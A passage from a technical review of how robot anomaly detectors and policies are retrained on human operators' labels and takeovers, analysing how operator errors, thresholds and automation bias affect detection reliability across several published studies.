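The method cannot detect some defects, whichever patches its library contains. In one type of cable defect, two wires have swapped places, so every patch looks normal and only the arrangement is wrong.

### Accuracy rose on reviewed images and fell elsewhere

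Without the gate, the average held-out AUROC fell in six categories (grid, transistor, pill, cable, tile and capsule), even though the AUROC on the review pool rose in all six. An engineer who watched only the reviewed images would have concluded that the detector was improving.

The pool figure rises because the detector memorises the corrected images, whose own patches are now in the library. For held-out images, the added patches mostly duplicate ones already there, and Abbas and colleagues say this redundancy disturbs decisions that were previously correct. Their explanation fits five of the categories, where the losses largely disappeared when the gate removed redundant patches. It doesn't fit grid, which still lost 0.031 with the gate. They rule out poor coverage as the cause but don't otherwise explain the loss.

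The same effect would hide a wrong dismissal, since a team that tested the detector against the operator's own labels would count the dismissed alarm as one more false alarm fixed. Robotics teams are strongly tempted to test on alarms that operators have already reviewed, because these are usually the easiest labelled data to get.

### What one wrong dismissal could cost

The simulated operator in these experiments never makes a mistake, so the damage from a wrong "normal" label has to be calculated. One such label can add 784 patches to the library. Abbas and colleagues compare two extremes of library size. In a ten-image library of 78 patches, the new patches would outnumber the old by ten to one. In a library at the maximum size of 12,000 patches, the new patches would make up about 6%.

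The second figure understates the risk for a newly installed detector, even one with a full training set. Libraries built from full training sets start with 470 to 3,065 patches, so a wrong dismissal on the first day would supply 63% of the smallest library once enlarged and 20% of the largest. A library approaches the 12,000-patch limit only after about a dozen ungated corrections.

Most of the 784 patches show the normal surroundings of the defect and do little harm. The score is an average over nine neighbours, which also gives some protection. Suppose a scratch covers three patches, and an almost identical scratch appears on a later product. Three of its nine nearest entries are now very close and the other six are as far away as before, so its score falls by about a third and it may still raise an alarm. After three such mistakes, all nine entries are close and the detector scores the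 scratch as normal. A single mistake has the same effect if the defect covers nine or more patches.

The novelty gate probably doesn't help here. It admits only patches that don't resemble the library, and patches that show a defect, such as a scratch, are usually the least like anything in it. On a wrongly dismissed image, the gate would therefore admit the defect and keep out only harmless background.

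Whenever an insertion would push the library over its limit, the software discards entries at random until 12,000 remain. Once the library is full, each full correction therefore removes about 6% of both the correct and the wrong patches, so half the patches from a wrong dismissal would be gone after 11 more corrections.

Abbas and colleagues want a trial with real inspectors before anyone uses the small-library version. They also suggest testing an option that lets unsure reviewers leave the library unchanged. This would suit a robot operator looking at a blurred frame.

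### Moving the alarm line under a limit on misses

Vishwakarma and colleagues adjust only the alarm threshold, aiming to keep the miss rate below a limit α, which they set at 5%. Like Yamada and colleagues, they treat normal inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" is a missed anomaly. Their scores are also reversed, so a high score means normal, and inputs at or below the threshold raise an alarm.

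At first, the line is so high that a person sees every input. The system stores the score of each input she calls an anomaly, so it can estimate the share of anomalies that would have passed under any lower line. Once some inputs pass without an alarm, the system also uses random checks of those inputs, weighted as described earlier. It adds a safety margin ψ because the estimate may be too low by chance, and picks the lowest line for which the estimate plus ψ stays within α.

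A threshold set the usual way, to accept 95% of normal inputs, missed between 60% and 96% of anomalies on a public benchmark. In tests with simulated scores and with images, the adaptive threshold kept the miss rate at or below 5% as long as conditions stayed the same.

The drawback is a long period of full review, because the line cannot move until ψ falls below α. In the simulated tests, this took 1,770 inputs when 20% of them were anomalies and 14,167 when 2.5% were, or about 354 anomalies in each case. If a patrol robot met one anomaly per 100 images, a person would have to review about 35,000 images before the system could reduce the workload.

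Even this assumes a smaller margin than the proof requires. The proven margin is

ψ = √( (3c / N) · [2 log log(3cN / 2) + log(2L / δ)] ),

where N is the number of anomalies found so far, L the number of candidate lines, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The factor c is 1 if a person has seen everything, and it grows as more of the anomalies come from random checks. With 1,000 candidate lines and the δ of 0.2 that the researchers used, ψ falls to 5% only after about 16,600 anomalies. For their experiments they kept the form of the expression but reduced its constants, tuning them on simulated coin tosses. The good results therefore belong to the tuned margin, and the guarantee belongs to one that would be too slow for most robots.

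Vishwakarma and colleagues assume that the operator answers correctly. Wrong answers can make the system underestimate its miss rate, because the estimate uses only inputs that she calls anomalies. If her wrong dismissals are random, they reduce the missed and the detected anomalies in the same proportion, so the estimate stays correct but takes longer to settle. However, she is more likely to dismiss anomalies that look normal. Suppose 100 anomalies arrive during full review, and ten of them score above a candidate line and would therefore be missed. If she dismisses six of the ten and none of the others, the system calculates a miss rate of 4 in 94, or 4.3%, when the true rate is 10%.

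Wrong confirmations have the opposite effect and could make the system useless. Suppose an operator reviews all 10,000 images from the patrol robot. She wrongly confirms 2% of the 9,900 normal images and wrongly dismisses 10% of the 100 anomalies, so 198 of the 288 images she labels as anomalies are normal. If those 198 have typical scores for normal images, any alarm threshold that lets more than about 7% of normal images through pushes the estimated miss rate above 5%, even if every real anomaly raises an alarm. She would therefore have to keep reviewing nearly everything. At the benchmark's usual rate of 20% anomalies, the same error rates would allow up to 61% of normal images to pass, so the method looks more tolerant of mistakes on benchmarks with many anomalies than it would be on a robot.

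### Retraining the score as well

Moving the threshold can't help if the detector gives dangerous and harmless inputs the same score. ASAT, the later system by Yamada and colleagues, therefore also retrains the scoring model, at first after every 100 new anomalies and later less often. Training pushes the scores of normal inputs above the threshold and the scores of anomalies below it. ASAT then recalculates the threshold with a safety margin, as before. It switches to a new model only if that model lets clearly more normal inputs pass than the old one.

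The tests used small everyday pictures as normal inputs and pictures from other collections as anomalies. Starting from one weak score, ASAT raised the share of normal pictures that passed without review by over 40% compared with adjusting only the threshold, and it kept the miss rate below 5%. It started more slowly because a changing score requires a wider margin.

When the kind of anomaly changed halfway through a test, ASAT missed more of the new anomalies than the version with a fixed score, because its training had specialised it in the old ones. ASAT recovered faster when it used only a window of the most recent anomalies. The researchers introduced this window for another purpose, but it would also limit how long a wrong label stays in use.

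The proof again covers a more cautious version of the system than the one tested. The proven version estimates misses only from anomalies found after the latest retraining, whereas the tested version used all the anomalies found. In these experiments and those of Vishwakarma and colleagues, operators also checked 20% of the inputs that raised no alarm. On the patrol robot, checking that share would mean reviewing nearly 1,900 extra images per round to find about two of the ten missed anomalies.

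An operator's mistakes would affect ASAT and the library method differently. ASAT takes its examples of normal inputs from the original training data and never trains on inputs the operator calls normal. If the operator wrongly dismisses an alarm, ASAT has one fewer anomaly to train on, but it isn't trained to treat that anomaly as normal. If the operator wrongly confirms an alarm, the input enters the training data as an anomaly and pushes the scores of similar normal inputs towards the alarm side. The library method has the opposite weakness because it stores wrongly dismissed inputs but doesn't store wrongly confirmed ones. Engineers who know which mistake their operators make more often could choose the update method accordingly.

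Yamada and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work. They suggest using corrections from research on label noise, which would require estimating the operator's error rates.

### Adding errors on purpose

Few experiments in anomaly detection include deliberately wrong answers. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *DQS*, say they knew of no earlier ones for time series (sensor readings recorded over time). They used simulated recordings of a car's powertrain that accumulate over 28 days. On days 1, 7, 14, 21 and 28, they trained a new detector on the unlabelled recordings so far and had a simulated expert label ten more. A search then chose the alarm threshold that best fitted all the labels collected so far. Wrong labels from earlier rounds therefore stayed in use, as they might on a robot, but they could affect only the threshold, not the detector's scores.

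The baseline in this study shows what contamination can do without any operator. It assumes that a set of unlabelled recordings is mostly normal and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. This rule is about as sensitive to contamination as a rule can be, because a single extreme anomaly is enough to raise the threshold, and anomalies accumulate along with the recordings. The F1 score dropped from 0.16 on day 1 to 0.04 on day 28. With the best possible threshold, it would have risen from 0.20 to 0.68, so the detector itself was improving.

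Correia and colleagues then had the simulated expert flip 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random, and compared four ways of selecting recordings for the expert. The table gives the F1 scores on day 28.

| Recordings sent to the expert | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Highest anomaly scores | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
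| Closest to the threshold | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Chosen for variety | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Each figure is an average over nine runs, with a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.23, so most of the differences mean little. Label errors did not appear to hurt the variety method on day 28, but on day 21 its F1 score fell from 0.50 without errors to 0.33 with 30% of labels wrong. The decline with random selection is clearer because it also appears on day 21, when the F1 score fell from 0.44 to 0.15. Every score in the table is still above the 0.04 from unlabelled data, so ten labels per round helped even when 30% of them were wrong.

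Label errors probably do the most harm under random selection because anomalies are rare. If 5% of the recordings were anomalies and the expert mislabelled 30% of each class, about nine in ten of her "anomaly" labels would be wrong. Sending her the highest-scoring recordings gives her more real anomalies and fewer normal recordings to mislabel. This selection resembles alarm review, so the result is mildly encouraging for use on robots. However, the simulated errors were random, whereas an operator who trusts the alarms would make most of her mistakes by agreeing with the detector when it is wrong.

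### Errors that cluster

Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, studied selection and wrong labels together, though for ordinary image classification. They started with a program that picks images to represent groups of similar ones, so that a few labels cover a large collection. A wrong label does extra harm because the program then counts the whole group as covered and picks from other groups. They added a filter that checks for suspicious labels after each batch. If it finds one, the program picks another image from the same group.

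The filter generally improved the program's accuracy when 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels were replaced at random. The benefit was less certain with labels from real sources. On a large set of clothing pictures from shopping websites, the filter estimated the share of wrong labels incorrectly, and the researchers had to supply the known figure of 38%. They also got better results on this set by training on all the labels than by discarding the suspicious ones.

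One reason may be that human mistakes cluster. Shafir and colleagues took small pictures in 100 categories that people had labelled, with about 40% of the labels wrong, and trained a simple classifier to predict from each picture whether its label was wrong. It was right about 65% of the time, and they compare this with the 50% expected if errors were evenly spread. However, always answering "correct" would be right about 60% of the time, and they measured the 65% on the pictures used for training. Wrong labels do concentrate in patches on a map that groups similar pictures, so the clustering seems real, but the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence of how strong it is.

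If an operator regularly overlooks thin wires, she will probably mislabel another image of one. Shafir and colleagues therefore tried a version that selects fewer images from groups with many suspicious labels. It did slightly better on the human-labelled pictures. On a robot, this version would save the operator time, but the detector would get the fewest labels for the hazards she finds hardest to see, unless someone else labelled them.

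### Selecting images of robot hazards

Of these experiments, the closest to robotics are in Mantegazza's 2024 thesis, which used camera images of hazards from mobile robots. He expected deployed robots to collect more images than anyone could inspect. In more than 6,500 experiments, he compared two new methods of selecting images for labelling with six existing ones. With that many experiments, stored labels have to replace the expert. He concluded that his two methods were the best at choosing informative images when the robot had collected many.

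Two years later, by contrast, Abbas and colleagues found that picking errors at random worked as well as picking those closest to the threshold on all 15 of their categories. The two findings are compatible because Abbas and colleagues' simulated operator usually corrected every error in the pool, so the order hardly affected the final library. A robot's operator can label only a small fraction of the images, so selection is likely to matter more. The powertrain study supports this. With one label per round, the day-28 F1 score was 0.53 when the program selected for variety and 0.16 when it selected at random.

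## Robots retrained on operator interventions over several rounds

In the benchmark experiments, a program supplied the labels. Several research groups have also retrained real robots on what people did when they took over the controls, usually for two or three rounds with tabletop robot arms. These studies are the closest evidence on whether human labelling in the loop makes robots more reliable.

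Over several rounds of retraining, the policy (the learned controller that chooses the robot's movements) may fail less often, the detector may catch more of the remaining failures or raise fewer false alarms, and people may have to help less. One can improve without the others. People's workload falls if the policy improves while the detector stays the same, but it also falls if the detector stops catching failures. Researchers have mostly measured the policy and the workload.

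### Takeovers as failure labels

Much of this work goes back to Sirius, a 2022 framework from the University of Texas at Austin. A person watches a robot arm the whole time and takes over when it goes wrong. The policy then trains on both the robot's and the person's movements, with extra weight on the person's. Because this requires constant watching, Liu and colleagues extended Sirius in 2023 with a runtime monitor that predicts errors and calls a person.

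Liu and colleagues train the monitor on intervention labels, so it can learn without the robot having to fail first. Their classifier labels every moment as failure (just before a takeover), human control or normal operation. They keep human control separate because people often take over in situations that closely resemble failures, and this made the classifier more accurate.

While the robot works, a dynamics model (a learned model of how the scene responds to the robot's actions) generates 200 possible continuations, each ten steps long. A novelty check measures how far the predicted states are from the original human demonstrations. If the states are close enough, the classifier estimates the risk of failure, averaged over the continuations. The monitor calls a person if the scene is too unfamiliar, or if the risk has exceeded 0.6 in at least five of the last ten states. In two simulated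 tasks, the novelty check and the classifier worked better together than either alone.

The person who responds may watch for a while and decide not to take over. This decision also becomes a label, because the system stores robot movements as normal operation unless a takeover soon follows. It stores movements that nobody watched as normal too. In the several-round model described under theory, this rule lets one round's misses cause more misses in the next.

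The novelty check compares scenes only with the original demonstrations, so it keeps flagging a strange scene however often operators let the robot continue. This gives some protection, but less against failures that look almost normal, such as a part sitting slightly beside its hole.

### How a late takeover can delay the next alarm

Intervention labels also depend on how quickly the operator reacts. Suppose the alarm sounds 10 seconds into a task, the operator needs 5 seconds to understand the situation and take control, and the system labels the 3 seconds before a takeover as failure. Seconds 12 to 15 are then labelled as failure, while seconds 10 to 12 are labelled as normal operation. A detector that learned these labels perfectly would raise its next alarm at second 12. If the operator were equally slow again, the alarm after that would come at second 14.

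If r is the operator's reaction time and w the length of the labelled window, each round delays the alarm by r − w seconds. Predicting l seconds ahead reduces the delay to r − w − l. If the operator reacts in less than w + l seconds, the alarm moves earlier instead. Pooling data from all rounds slows the drift in either direction.

These numbers are invented, and Liu and colleagues do not report their operators' reaction times. The example still shows that the window has to be long enough for the slowest operator, but a longer window labels more harmless movements as failures when the operator is quick.

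### Success with human help

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in the second and third rounds. For comparison, it includes ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method that also calls for help but does not use takeovers to learn what a failure looks like. ThriftyDAgger estimates risk from the robot's own successful and failed attempts, and novelty from disagreement between several copies of the policy.

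| Task | Runtime monitor, round 2 | Runtime monitor, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 2 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2 | 98.7 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 83.5 | 92.5 | 50.9 | 57.5 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0 | 82.9 | 62.0 | 70.0 |

In these figures, a task counts as a success even if a person rescued it. There is no figure for the monitor's first round, when a person watched everything to provide the first intervention labels.

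The runtime monitor did better on every task with about the same number of interventions, but it already had this advantage in round 2. From round 2 to round 3, its success rate rose by an average of 4.7 points and ThriftyDAgger's by 3.7, though ThriftyDAgger gained more on gear assembly. The monitor had less room to improve on the simulated tasks, but the comparison still shows that success can rise between rounds without a detector that learns from takeovers. Both methods also retrained the policy, which could explain much of the gain.

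Liu and colleagues tested the detector separately by having a person watch complete runs and take over whenever the robot seemed to be in trouble. They then divided the number of time steps that both the person and the detector marked as failures by the number that either marked. This ratio ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the four tasks, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for ThriftyDAgger.

If the person and the detector each marked ten seconds, an overlap of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on only four. The alarms may still be useful, because an alarm a few seconds early can prevent a failure and still lower the overlap. The test also uses the operator's judgement as the correct answer, so a detector scores better if it misses the same problems she does.

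A single person supervised each task, so it is unclear how much the results depend on that person's habits. Liu and colleagues suggest a larger study of how people intervene. They also point out that their tasks were slow enough for a person to correct most mistakes, which may not be possible with a fast-moving robot.

### An alarm threshold that follows the intervention rate

In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to groups of robots that share data and a single policy for many tasks. They tested the system, Sirius-Fleet, on 12 simulated household tasks and 10 real ones, with five operators.

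Sirius-Fleet updates its failure classifier with labels from the latest round only. A wrong label therefore affects fewer updates than in the 2023 monitor, which reuses it every round, although some of its effect may remain in the classifier's weights. But each update also uses fewer labels, and a wrong one has more influence as the robot improves and operators take over less often. On the real robot, the researchers collected 60 runs per task in each round. If operators take over once in 30% of those runs, one unnecessary takeover is one of 18 failure labels. If they take over in only 10%, it is one of six.

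The novelty check in the 2023 monitor used only human demonstrations. In Sirius-Fleet, it learns from data that operators have influenced, grouping scenes from all deployment rounds into clusters and measuring how far a new scene is from the nearest cluster. A frequent scene can therefore become familiar even if the robot handled it badly.

The alarm threshold for this distance changes between rounds too. It is set at a percentile, θ, of the distances in validation data, so a higher θ means that a scene must be more unusual to raise an alarm. The paper gives the formula

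θ = 95.2 − 17.7 · e^(−3.2p),

where p is the human intervention ratio, used as a measure of how well the robot performs.

As printed, the formula contradicts the paper's explanation. The threshold is supposed to loosen when a robot does well on a task, meaning that people intervene less. But if p falls from 30% to 10%, θ falls from the 88.4th percentile to the 82.3rd, so the threshold becomes stricter. The paper's graph of the same curve has 1 − p, the share of the work that the robot does alone, on the horizontal axis. If we put 1 − p into the formula, θ rises from about the 93.3rd percentile to the 94.2nd, which matches the explanation. The researchers very probably used 1 − p.

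The intervention ratio also depends on how carefully operators watch. If an operator gets careless and misses two thirds of the robot's mistakes, the ratio may fall from 30% to 10% without any improvement in the robot. The threshold then loosens, the robot alerts the operator less often, and the operator has fewer chances to intervene.

The formula limits this effect. In the example, the share of validation scenes beyond the threshold falls only from 6.7% to 5.8%. Even if nobody ever intervened, θ would rise only to about the 94.5th percentile. The effect is larger for robots that need a lot of help. If the ratio fell from 80% to 40%, the share beyond the threshold would fall from 14.1% to 7.4%.

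Errors in the clusters could do more harm, because the formula does not protect against them. If a failure happens often enough to form its own cluster, similar failures will be very close to it and won't raise a novelty alarm at any of these thresholds. Detecting them then depends on the failure classifier, which learns from the same operators' takeovers.

The researchers report that over three rounds, the robot's success without help rose by 13% in simulation and by 45% on the real arm. With human help, success exceeded 95% in both settings. These results show that the policy improved and that the system works well with people. The researchers also compared the detector with human takeovers on five simulated tasks, and agreement ranged from 45% to 99%. They did this to compare parts of the method, not to track the detector across rounds.

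The examples show that the label "failure" can be broad. In one run, the operator took over once because the arm was not aiming at the object, once because it paused while grasping, and once because it was too stiff to bend down. A pause does not always lead to a failure, but if an impatient operator takes over at every pause, the detector will learn to report pauses as failures.

### Takeovers that make the policy worse

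The policy also learns to imitate the operator's movements during takeovers, and these may be poor. *ROVE* (2026) describes this problem on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, and a motion-capture system transfers the operator's body and hand movements to the robot. Even skilled operators hesitated at first, pulled a hand back or needed time to match the robot's posture.

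When the researchers trained the policy to imitate every movement in the takeovers, it did worse on both test tasks than the policy they had started with. It often became hesitant, like the operators it had learned from. HG-DAgger, the method they used for this comparison, assumes that all human corrections are good.

ROVE instead divides a takeover into adaptation, while the operator gets used to the robot's position, and recovery, when the task starts to progress again. A separate model, called the critic, estimates how promising each state is. The penalty is 1 point for each time step and 500 for a failure. ROVE applies the failure penalty at the end of adaptation rather than at the moment of takeover.

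Suppose adaptation takes 60 steps and recovery another 200. Halfway through adaptation, about 230 steps remain, and the state is worth about −730 because the penalty is still to come. If the penalty had been applied at the takeover, the state would be worth about −230, and the policy might learn to copy the operator's fumbling because it would look like part of a successful recovery.

On a whiteboard-erasing task, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials when the penalty came after adaptation and in 10 of 20 when it came at the takeover, with the critic's other settings unchanged. This is close to a test of takeover timing, but the evidence is weak. The difference could easily be chance, and the researchers changed only the label, not when the operator took over. They also cut the pause between stopping the robot and starting human control out of the recordings, so the critic never learned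 from that part of the delay.

With a shorter planning horizon and the later penalty, ROVE's success rate on the whiteboard task rose from 45% to 80% over three iterations. On a second task, putting bread into a toaster, it rose from 57% to 87%. ROVE does not use its critic as an alarm; in its experiments, a human supervisor decided when the robot needed help.

### Who should decide when to take over?

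Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, tested whether a robot learns more when an alarm triggers human takeovers or when a person chooses their timing. In one version, a skilled operator watched the robot and chose when to step in. In the other, the operator took over when the robot's alarm sounded. Both versions started with the same controller and had the same data and training budgets. The researchers also tested an earlier alarm method, Diff-DAgger, but with a different controller.

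| What triggered the takeover | Block stacking, final success | Garment folding, final success |
|---|---|---|
| EqC alarm | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Diff-DAgger alarm (different controller) | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Skilled operator | 58.3% | 55.0% |

With the EqC alarm, block stacking started at 0% and needed 30 takeovers to reach this level. Garment folding started at 30% and needed 12 takeovers over two rounds. Each final figure averages three separate runs of 20 trials, so the gap between the alarm and the operator is too large to be explained by chance in a few trials.

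The comparison doesn't show what the operator did wrong. They may have stepped in when the robot would have managed alone, or waited until the robot was unusually hard to rescue. Another operator might have done better. Still, if the timing of an operator's takeovers gives the policy poor examples, it may also give poor labels to a detector that treats takeovers as failures.

The EqC alarm does not learn from such labels. The controller starts with a random movement and improves it step by step, using a learned score of how well the movement suits the situation. The controller learns from human demonstrations how fast this score should rise. The alarm sounds if the score repeatedly rises much faster or slower than expected.

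Unlike the Sirius systems, EqC adds only the expert's recoveries to the training data and leaves out the movements the robot made without help. This avoids storing missed failures as normal operation. But the policy and the alarm use the same network, so learning from a recovery will probably make the alarm go off less often in similar situations. This is the intended effect if the recovery was good, but if the expert demonstrated something unsafe, the robot could learn to do the same without asking for help.

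### Labels based on the outcome

An unusual scene may be harmless, so some researchers set and test their alarms using task outcomes. Zhang and colleagues marked simulated runs as successes or failures and used 10% of them to choose the alarm settings, aiming for false alarms in about 10% of successful runs. On the remaining 90%, the alarm caught 77.9% of failures and sounded in 8.5% of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for Diff-DAgger. This tests the alarm against failures instead of an operator's opinion, but it does not show whether the alarm improves from round to round.

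In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) also base their threshold on outcomes. Their detector compares the robot's run so far with each human demonstration and uses the distance to the closest one as its score. A run that stays far from all demonstrations has probably gone wrong. In each round, the researchers set the threshold from the successful runs among 30 trials and tested the detector on 30 more.

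The detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy over four real tasks. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. In a more detailed comparison on two of the tasks, the detector reached 94.5% for pouring marbles but only 80.2% for hanging a mug. It sometimes raised a false alarm when the robot took a long time to grasp the mug, and it was slow to detect some early failures.

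A few wrong outcome labels could raise this kind of threshold considerably. Suppose 20 of the 30 trials succeed and the threshold is the 95th percentile of the successful trials' scores, close to the second-highest. If someone also marks two failed runs as successes, and both score higher than all the real successes, the threshold rises almost to the lower of the two failures' scores. The detector would then miss most failures that look less unusual than that one. In the tests, a run counted as a failure if the robot did not finish within a time limit, which left less room for such mistakes than an operator's general impression would.

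The published rule for learning from operators' feedback also appears to contain a mistake. The threshold is the (1 − δ) percentile of the scores from successful runs. According to the paper, the system lowers δ after a missed failure and raises it after a false alarm. But lowering δ raises the threshold, which makes another missed failure more likely. A detector built to the printed rule would therefore adjust its threshold in the wrong direction even when the feedback was correct. The accuracy tests don't show which rule the software used, because the researchers kept the threshold fixed during them.

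People can sometimes judge an outcome better than the robot's cameras can. *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) shows a plug that looks fully inserted from the main camera, but a person standing nearby can see that it isn't, and the paper treats the person's answer as correct. A detector that used only this camera would receive nearly identical pictures with opposite labels. More labels from the same person would not help it tell them apart, but another camera or a force sensor might.

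### Replacing the operator with an AI model

In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model instead of an operator to identify from video when and why each failed run went wrong. Software then rebuilt the scene in a simulator, where the policy practised variations of it.

The researchers tested the diagnoses on 80 runs that people had labelled. GPT-5.5 correctly identified both the stage and the cause in 69 of them (86%), and a second attempt raised this to 74. On a working robot, however, nobody would know which first answers needed another attempt. The six remaining errors involved small changes in camera position or lighting, which the model could not reliably distinguish from events in the task.

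Over three cycles of practice in the simulator, the robot's success rate at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. At picking fruit, it rose from 40% to 100% in the first cycle and stayed there. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The AI model that made the diagnoses did not learn from its earlier answers, so its mistakes could not accumulate within that model from one cycle to the next.

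A wrong diagnosis is also less harmful here than a wrong "normal" label in an anomaly detector. The robot may practise the wrong situation, but the simulator still checks whether it completes the task. When the researchers replaced the diagnoses with broad random variation, average success in the difficult conditions fell from 90% to 77.5%, still far above the original policy's 26%.

In an additional garment-folding experiment, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the expert with a robot agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which took over when the EqC alarm sounded. The agent had first studied the human demonstrations and practised on the real robot. After one update with six of the agent's recoveries, the policy's success rate rose from 30% to 100% in 20 trials. An agent avoids the delays and lapses of a tired operator, but it may make systematic mistakes of its own, which the policy would then imitate.

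### Learning a fault from one example

In 2025, researchers at TU Delft described a detector that uses a Gaussian process to learn a new fault from one human-labelled example. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value from known examples, giving more influence to those more similar to the new case. The textbook version shows how one wrong example can affect this kind of model.

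Let 1 stand for a fault and 0 for normal, and suppose the model initially expects 0 everywhere. After one example labelled as a fault, a case at distance d from it receives the score

e^(−d²/(2ℓ²)) / (1 + s²),

where ℓ controls how far the example's influence reaches and s² allows for noise in the labels. With s² = 0.1, the score is 0.91 for an identical case, 0.55 at distance ℓ and 0.12 at distance 2ℓ. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, one wrong confirmation therefore causes false alarms for everything within a distance of about ℓ.

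The operator will see those false alarms and can correct them. One "normal" label for an identical case lowers its score to 0.48, just below the threshold. Cases of this kind may still score near the threshold until she has given a few more correct labels.

A wrong dismissal is harder to notice because the score was already 0 and stays there. But Gaussian processes also estimate uncertainty, and a detector can call a person when uncertainty is high. After one "normal" label, the variance for an identical case falls from 1 to 0.09. That would be too low to trigger another call about the fault, so the operator would get no second chance to recognise it. Getting a second opinion before accepting a "normal" label would add little work, since the detector needs so few labels.

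### What a lower intervention rate means

After two updates, ARMADA's intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA's rate had started higher, however, because its way of handling failures requires more human involvement at first. When it detects a failure, it moves the robot back to an earlier position while a person puts the objects back in place.

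The ARMADA paper also claims a more than fourfold increase in success over earlier methods, but this refers to the size of the improvement, not the final success rate. ARMADA's success rate rose by an average of 25.9% over three evaluation rounds, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The gain was noticeably smaller when the robot was not moved back after failures, so ARMADA's advantage did not come from its detector alone.

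An alarm also lets one person help several robots. With three robots working in parallel, Yu and colleagues collected more than twice as many human interventions in the same time as with one robot. This is more useful to the company running the robots than an idle operator, but the operator watches less and takes over more, often on a robot whose last few minutes she has not seen. She could therefore be slower to understand what went wrong, which could affect the labels.

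Both Sirius systems combine success and human work into one score:

success rate / (1 + H/T),

where H is the amount of human intervention and T is the total number of time steps. Suppose a system succeeds 95% of the time with an intervention ratio of 10%. Its score is 0.86. A system that succeeds only 90% of the time with a ratio of 4% gets almost exactly the same score. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on the task. Dropping a few more coffee pods may be acceptable, but missing more people in a robot's path is not.

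The score also doesn't show why operators intervened less. The policy may have improved, the detector may have stopped alerting them, or they may have paid less attention. Random checks of complete runs can distinguish these causes if someone other than the operator on duty records the failures.

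## Experiments on people who check a machine's suggestions

Researchers who retrain robots on operators' answers rarely record how often those answers are wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how often people make mistakes when checking a machine's suggestions, but in offices, laboratories and online studies rather than next to a robot.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, can lead an operator to confirm false alarms and miss anomalies in images the detector did not flag. An operator who distrusts the detector is more likely to dismiss true alarms.

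### When one answer takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 paid online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a suggested value, and said whether that value was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and knew which were wrong.

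The experiment varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Only answers to the last seven suggestions counted towards the results, and four of those suggestions were wrong.

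Participants who had to type in a correction rejected fewer suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared after Beck and colleagues adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. The results show that the extra work had little effect on accuracy, although the paper's abstract presents the work as harmful.

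The effect of such a shift on accuracy depends on the share of suggestions that are wrong. Suppose people accept 3 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions and reject 9 points fewer of the correct ones. With four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, accuracy rises by (3 × 9 − 4 × 3)/7, or about 2 points, as in the experiment. On the patrol robot from the invented example, 495 of the 585 alarms were false. The same shift would add about 15 wrong confirmations and prevent about 8 wrong dismissals, so accuracy would fall. The shift may still be worthwhile for a detector that stores dismissed images as normal.

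On many robots, confirming an alarm probably takes more work than dismissing it, because the operator must then stop the robot or write a report. The experiment suggests that this extra work would make the operator more likely to dismiss alarms wrongly. Beck and colleagues recommend having one person judge a suggestion and another do any work that follows, so that the person judging gains nothing by accepting it.

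The first three suggestions had no clear effect on later answers, and neither did the bonus. The bonus may have been too small, or the task may have been too hard for extra effort to help. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. One correct suggestion took similar knowledge to check, and only 21% of the answers to it were right.

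Robot operators make a similar judgement when they decide whether screws on the floor matter to this robot on this mission. Their error rate will probably be much higher on such cases than on obvious ones, but the simple corrections for label noise assume that it doesn't depend on how hard the case is.

### Finding what the machine left out

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) recruited 18 clinicians, 14 of them still medical students. Each spent about eight hours marking medical terms in hospital notes, and chose a label for each term from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts.

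In the second half of the study, most participants received notes in which software had already marked about three quarters of the terms. All these marks were in the right place, but 15% had the wrong label. One group also saw marks on words that should not have been marked. Three clinicians worked without marks, for comparison.

The clinicians accepted over 99% of the fully correct marks and corrected most of the errors they could see. However, the median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels, and the group with misplaced marks kept a third of them.

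The clinicians who received suggestions did worse on the terms the software had not marked. The median clinician with suggestions found 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for the clinicians without suggestions. A comparison group of three is very small, but the participants' own earlier results show the same pattern. Between the two halves of the study, those who received suggestions dropped by an average of 12 points on unmarked terms, while those without gained 4. Yet all the participants with suggestions believed the marks had made the remaining terms easier to find.

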